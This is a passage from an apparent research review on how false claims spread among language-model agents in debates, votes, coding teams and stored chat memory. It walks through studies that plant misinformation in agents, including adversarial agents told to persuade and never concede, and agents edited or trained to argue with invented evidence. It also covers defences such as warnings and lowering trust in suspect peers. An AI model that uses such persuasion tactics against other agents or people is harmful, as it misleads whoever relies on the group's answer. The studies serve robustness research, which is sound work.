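The table suggests that the model uses some of the same weights for user messages as for references and tools, and that user and peer messages take effect at similar layers. These findings link peers to references only indirectly, through users. They don't show that peers and references share a mechanism, because the model could use one set of weights for both users and references and a different set of heads for both users and peers.

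A direct test looks feasible because the last three studies all used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers could switch off the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found, then present the same false sentence as the user's view, as another model's answer and as a line in a retrieved passage, keeping its position and message role the same. If all three versions lost a similar share of their influence, this would be the first direct support for a shared mechanism across the three sources. Researchers would also need to check that the model could still find a fact in a passage when nothing contradicted it, because a model that could no longer use passages would also appear to resist false ones.

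## What discussion adds to exposure

The predictable-group claim is about agents that talk to one another, so its test compares their debate with the exposure-matched baseline, a vote without discussion. For a question with two options, a short calculation shows how that vote should behave at every level of exposure.

### Three voters who never talk

Suppose three copies of a model answer a question and the majority decides. A copy is right with probability $p$ if it has not read the false passage and $q$ if it has. Assume for now that the copies err independently. The vote is right if at least two copies are right, which gives a probability $V_k$ for each number $k$ of exposed copies:

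$$
\begin{aligned}
V_0 &= p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)\\
V_1 &= p^2 + 2p(1-p)q\\
V_2 &= p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)q^2\\
V_3 &= q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)
\end{aligned}
$$

In $V_2$, for instance, either the unexposed copy and at least one exposed copy are right, or the unexposed copy is wrong and both exposed copies are right. The results for $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$ are as follows.

| Exposed copies | Average accuracy of the three copies | Accuracy of the majority vote |
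|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.468 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.216 |

When one of three copies reads the passage, the average score of the copies falls by 0.20, but the score of their majority vote falls by only 0.108 because the other two copies usually outvote the exposed one. This effect is called dilution. Once most copies have read the passage, the majority vote scores worse than the average copy. Three exposed copies score 0.216 by majority vote, although each scores 0.3 alone.

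The formulas fail when errors are correlated, as they usually are among copies of one model. In the extreme case, all copies under the same conditions give the same answer to a given question. Two exposed or two unexposed copies therefore always form a majority, so the group scores 0.9 with zero or one exposed agent and 0.3 with two or three. If a debate with two exposed agents scored 0.40, comparing it with the formula's 0.468 would suggest that discussion reduced accuracy, even though discussion raised it above the true baseline of 0.3.

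### Debate against the matched vote

To test debate, Becker and colleagues built MINT, a set of 10,278 misleading passages for 1,142 questions. The questions come from three tasks: facts that take several steps to work out, sentences with a blank and two possible fillings, and short scenarios to judge as ethical or unethical. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement for each question and rewrote it in eight forms, including rumor, satire and conspiracy theory. One question is which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the false statement is about the country with code 856 and its supposed cultural exchange with Vietnam.

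In tests of Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, a false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model and task. Passages on other subjects and empty filler lowered it by at most 0.06, except in one case where it fell by 0.19. The style of the false passage made little difference.

In the debates, three agents running the same model spoke in a fixed order, and each could read the recent messages and the current draft answer. Zero to three of them were also given the plain false statement. Under the "voting" rule, the agents voted anonymously after the third turn, and ties extended the debate to at most five turns. Under the "consensus" rule, the last speaker's answer counted. The matched vote used three independent samples from the same model at the same exposure.

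GPT-OSS-120B's errors on the ethics questions were far from independent. A single sample scored 0.863 without the false statement and 0.321 with it. The second and third columns below apply the calculations above to those two scores, and the last two columns show the observed results.

| Exposed | Vote if errors are independent | Vote if errors always repeat | Measured vote | Debate, voting rule |
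|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.886 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.821 | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.731 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.479 | 0.321 | 0.386 | 0.526 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.243 | 0.321 | 0.301 | 0.430 |

In every row, the measured vote is closer to the column for repeated errors. Predicting the vote from single-model averages alone would have put the debate's contribution at 0.05 with two exposed agents, when it was 0.14.

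The next table gives the same comparison for all three models. Each value is the debate's accuracy minus the matched vote's accuracy under the voting rule.

| Model and task | 1 of 3 exposed | 2 of 3 exposed | 3 of 3 exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, facts | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3, ethics | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3, blanks | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| GLM-4.7, facts | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
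| GLM-4.7, ethics | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.24 |
| GLM-4.7, blanks | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| GPT-OSS, facts | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| GPT-OSS, ethics | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| GPT-OSS, blanks | −0.06 | +0.12 | +0.10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate never significantly beat the matched vote. On the ethics questions, debate did worse than the vote for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 under voting and by 0.15 to 0.20 under consensus. With two or three misinformed agents, debate recovered up to 0.24 under voting and up to 0.29 under consensus. Llama was an exception on the fill-in-the-blank sentences, where it did worse than the vote at every level of exposure. When no agent had read anything false, debate and vote were usually indistinguishable.

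The predictable-group claim is therefore false for these models, and discussion can push the result in either direction. A vote keeps most of its accuracy while misinformed agents are a minority and loses it abruptly when they become the majority, whereas debate declines more gradually. Even so, a fully misinformed debate ended 0.16 to 0.45 below a single uninformed sample, so the false text had a much larger effect than the discussion.

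Three features of the design limit how much of the difference the exchange itself explains.

The debates used only the 395 questions for which two judge models had confirmed that the false statement was misleading. On the two tasks with fixed options, these statements did much more harm than the average false statement. Both judges were also among the three models tested.

In a debate, the passage was part of the agent's description in the system message, which the agent received again at every turn, while in the vote it appeared once, at the end of a user message. The baseline therefore matches the debate in the number of exposed agents but not in how they were exposed. This difference matters because changing a message's role can alter how far a model follows a claim.

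Agents in a debate also get several chances to reconsider. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the vote used fewer than 5,000. When all three agents have the same false statement, no agent brings in outside information, yet GLM-4.7 gained 0.24 on the ethics questions. More votes alone do not produce this gain, because a majority vote of fifteen exposed samples scored 0.149 on those questions, against 0.442 for the debate. A single agent that revised its draft over several turns might do as well as the debate, but the experiment did not test this.

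### How one wrong answer spreads

Becker and colleagues also tracked individual answers through the debates with one misinformed agent. That agent gave the intended wrong answer in its first turn in 30% to 64% of debates. When an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed agent, it adopted that agent's answer by the next turn in 10% to 32% of cases. When it disagreed with another uninformed agent, it adopted the other's answer in 26% to 71% of cases.

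A misinformed agent was thus less persuasive than an ordinary dissenter, but its peers did not necessarily detect the error. When two uninformed agents disagree, the dissenter usually has the right answer, which a model may be more likely to accept.

The misinformed agent caused harm by disagreeing so often. It differed from a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. As a result, debates averaged 0.17 to 0.53 switches towards its answer, but only 0.03 to 0.15 towards an uninformed peer's.

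Speaking order also mattered. Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. In another set of debates, where the misinformed agent always spoke last, Llama's agents seemed to follow it on the factual questions 60 percentage points more often than they followed an uninformed dissenter. The difference disappeared when the researchers randomized the misinformed agent's position. Under the consensus rule, the last speaker also decides for the group, which helps explain why consensus did worse than voting on the ethics questions when one agent was misinformed.

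The misinformed and uninformed agents influenced each other. On the ethics questions, the share of uninformed agents with the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to between 26% and 31% in the third, while the misinformed agent's rate fell from between 53% and 64% to between 31% and 47%. Compared with a plain vote, this mixing makes the group less accurate when the misinformed are a minority and more accurate when they are the majority.

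### Two verdicts on debate

According to the abstract of the paper's first version, dated 15 June 2026, debate reduces the loss from misinformation compared with prompting a single agent, especially when most agents have not read the false text. The later version instead attributes this apparent robustness to dilution.

Both statements can be true of the same data, as GPT-OSS-120B's ethics results in the later version show. A debate in which one of three agents had the false statement scored 0.731, which is 0.41 higher than the 0.321 for a single sample with the statement. But only a third of the debating group was exposed, while the single sample was fully exposed. The matched vote, which had the same exposure as the debate, scored 0.848, so the discussion itself lowered the score by about 0.12.

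The two versions also differ on what majorities do. In June, Becker and colleagues wrote that majorities can often steer misinformed agents back to correct answers. The later version reports that in five-agent debates, only 10% to 36% of misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Uninformed majorities mostly won by outvoting the others. Many claims that discussion makes groups robust rest on comparing a group with one agent, and this revision is a good reason to check how many members of those groups had seen the error.

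### A one-sentence warning

The simplest remedy in the study was a sentence added to every agent's instructions, saying that any extra information might be wrong and that agents should check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had the false statement, this sentence reliably raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 0.18 under voting and 0.28 under consensus. When only one agent had the false statement, it helped only where the other two were not already determining the group's answer, by 0.06 to 0.10. When the extra information was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −0.06 and +0.03, and none of these changes was statistically significant under voting.

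An additional "verifier" agent read the finished discussion and listed unsupported claims before the vote. Its reports changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and for two models they lowered it on the ethics questions. The reports may have come too late, since the agents had already stated their solutions.

A developer would give this kind of warning to a single model that reads doubtful documents, and here it also protected groups. But the researchers tested it only in debates. The warning may have made each agent better at judging its own passage, in which case it would help a plain vote just as much.

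### Errors a team can work around

A programming team offers a different kind of protection, because many programs can do the same job. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, assembled teams of a project manager, three coders and an agent that ran the finished code. They gave one coder a false belief about something the task seemed to need, either by editing the model's weights or by putting the false claim in the coder's prompt. For example, Python programmers remove duplicates from a list with `set()`, but the researchers made one coder favour `distinct()`, a function Python does not have.

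The false belief hardly changed the teams' success. Teams of Qwen 2.5 7B agents passed 71.5% of the tests without it and between 71.0% and 71.7% with it. Teams of Llama 3.1 8B agents passed 30.7% without it and between 28.9% and 31.2% with it. The weakest model, InternLM 7B, fell from 5.0% to as low as 3.5%.

The researchers call this self-repair, since the teams more often wrote code that avoided the disputed function. But the increase was small. Qwen's programs already avoided the function 61.6% of the time when nobody had been misled, and this rose to at most 64.8%. Most of the protection therefore came from the tasks, which seldom depended on the disputed fact. A team asked which director is from the US has no comparable way to avoid relying on a false belief.

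When the researchers edited model weights to introduce ten false beliefs instead of one, the share of attempts in which Llama teams produced any code fell from 99.4% to 62.4%. They describe this as the limit of self-repair. But the success rate, which counts missing programs as failures, fell only from 29.9% to 28.4%, so most of the additional attempts that produced no code would presumably have failed anyway.

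The study has no matched single-model comparison. The researchers compared misled teams with teams that were not misled, but not with three coders working separately, one of them misled. In that setup, the other two coders might have supplied correct code without any discussion, which would again be dilution.

### Influence that repeats

In a discussion, an agent can hear the same wrong answer in every round. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with an equation that sociologists use for human groups, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Let $b_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives to an answer in round $t$, and let $s_i$ be its original belief. Then

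$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big].$$

The number $\gamma_i$ measures how strongly the agent holds to its original belief, $\alpha_i$ how much of its latest belief it keeps, and $w_{ij}$ how much weight it gives to each neighbour $j$.

Suppose one agent insists on Wang in every round, while two others begin with a belief of 0.9 in Richter. Each of the two has $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0$, and weighs its two neighbours equally. After one round their belief in Richter is

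$$0.2(0.9) + 0.8\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0)\right) = 0.54.$$

Richter is still ahead. Their belief in Richter falls to about 0.40 after the second round and about 0.34 after the third, then settles at 0.30. A test with a single message would have shown both agents keeping the right answer, but applying the same rule repeatedly makes them both lose it. If they had no attachment to their original belief ($\gamma = 0$), their belief in Richter would fall to zero.

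More honest agents weaken the effect. With the same settings, the belief settles at 0.45 when there are four honest agents instead of two, and at 0.62 when there are nine. Abedini and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their analysis and add that agents can also resist by holding more firmly to their first beliefs or by trusting suspect neighbours less. However, large groups are expensive to run, and stubborn agents have trouble agreeing. Abedini and colleagues prefer a defence that lowers the trust between agents during the discussion when one appears to be an adversary.

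They report that the equation closely matches how groups of language models change their opinions, across several model families and patterns of who talks to whom. This bears on the weaker form of the reduction, in which a debate is only a chain of single handoffs. If researchers measured $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $w$ on single models and the equation then predicted how a group would behave, single-model measurements would be enough to predict group behavior. A good fit to discussions that have already taken place would not show this. The study also lacks a matched baseline, because it compares groups with an equation rather than with independent samples exposed to the same text.

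The adversary in this work also differs from an agent that is merely mistaken, because an attacker instructs it to be persuasive and never to concede. In the debates with MINT passages, misinformed agents often abandoned their wrong answers even though the false statement stayed in their prompts.

### Stored and retold

False claims can outlast the conversation in which they arose. The 2024 chatroom study by Ju and colleagues demonstrated this early, using small models that are now old. The researchers altered one of five agents so that it treated a false claim as true, such as that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football, and trained it to argue with invented evidence. The other agents increasingly accepted the claim as the chat went on.

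Before testing groups, the researchers presented the same false answers to single models. The next table shows how often each model gave the false answer on one of their question sets.

| Model | Question alone | With the false answer stated | With evidence the same model had invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.5% | 47.7% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 75.7% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0% | 96.0% | 96.7% |

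A single prompt was therefore enough to make these models accept most of the falsehoods, although they often did not answer correctly to begin with. Vicuna answered only 50.5% of the questions correctly without help. Among the studies of stored claims, this is the closest to a matched single-model comparison, but the single models read one answer or one piece of evidence, whereas an agent in the chatroom read several messages from several speakers. Acceptance could have grown over the chat only because the amount of false text grew. Giving one model the whole transcript at once would test that.

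Some agents stored the chat for later searches, with one entry per participant per round. The false claims could still influence these agents outside the chatroom, after the altered agent was gone. Five agents discussing one question for three rounds leave fifteen entries. If the other four accept the false fact by the last round, a search can return five entries that support it, all traceable to the one altered agent. A reader who sees only the entries cannot tell them from five independent reports, although by the reasoning of the earlier worked case they should count as one source.

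A retelling of a discussion can leave out the speakers entirely. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested this with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions. They named their subject the Mandela effect, after the common false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. A model first answered each question alone. It then read a conversation in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer, and answered again, either directly afterwards or in a new conversation where its only background was a short summary of the earlier conversation's conclusions. The table gives harmful revision rates for some of the models when the other agents had no special roles.

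| Model | Directly after the conversation | With only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

In 12 of the 13 models, the summary did less harm than the full conversation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to memory decay, but the model's weights are the same in both tests and only the text it reads differs. A summary omits much of the invented evidence, which should make it less convincing. It can also omit that the claim came from other agents and that anyone doubted it, which may be why Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the summary.

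The researchers also ran a version in which five agents had assigned roles, such as an expert who lends authority and a doubter who eventually gives in. GPT-5's reported harmful revision rate with the summary in this version was 1.7%, which is inconsistent with its reported error rate of 39.3% in the same condition. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong on its own, so if it lost only 1.7% of its correct answers, its error rate could not exceed about 19%. The figures for most of the other models in that condition are inconsistent in the same way, so the condition's results are best left aside.

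Training made the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, more resistant to false claims, but with a side effect that depended on the training examples. Before training, the model lost 99.5% of its correct answers directly after the conversation with assigned roles. Training on examples of resisting false claims cut this to 18.2%, but the model then lost 38.5% of its correct answers even when the other agents supported them. Adding examples in which the other agents were right reduced that loss to 1.1%, while the loss under false claims was 21.5%.

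The study compares each model with its own unaided answers, so it measures harmful revision properly. It has no matched single-model comparison, since the false text always came from a group. For the summary, however, part of that comparison follows from the design. A model answering in a new conversation has no memory of the old one beyond what its prompt contains, so a fresh copy that was never in the group would respond the same way to the same summary. The agent is then a single model reading a false document, which fits the reduction. The group contributed the document, and it remains open whether a discussion among five agents produces a more misleading summary than one model would after reading a false article.
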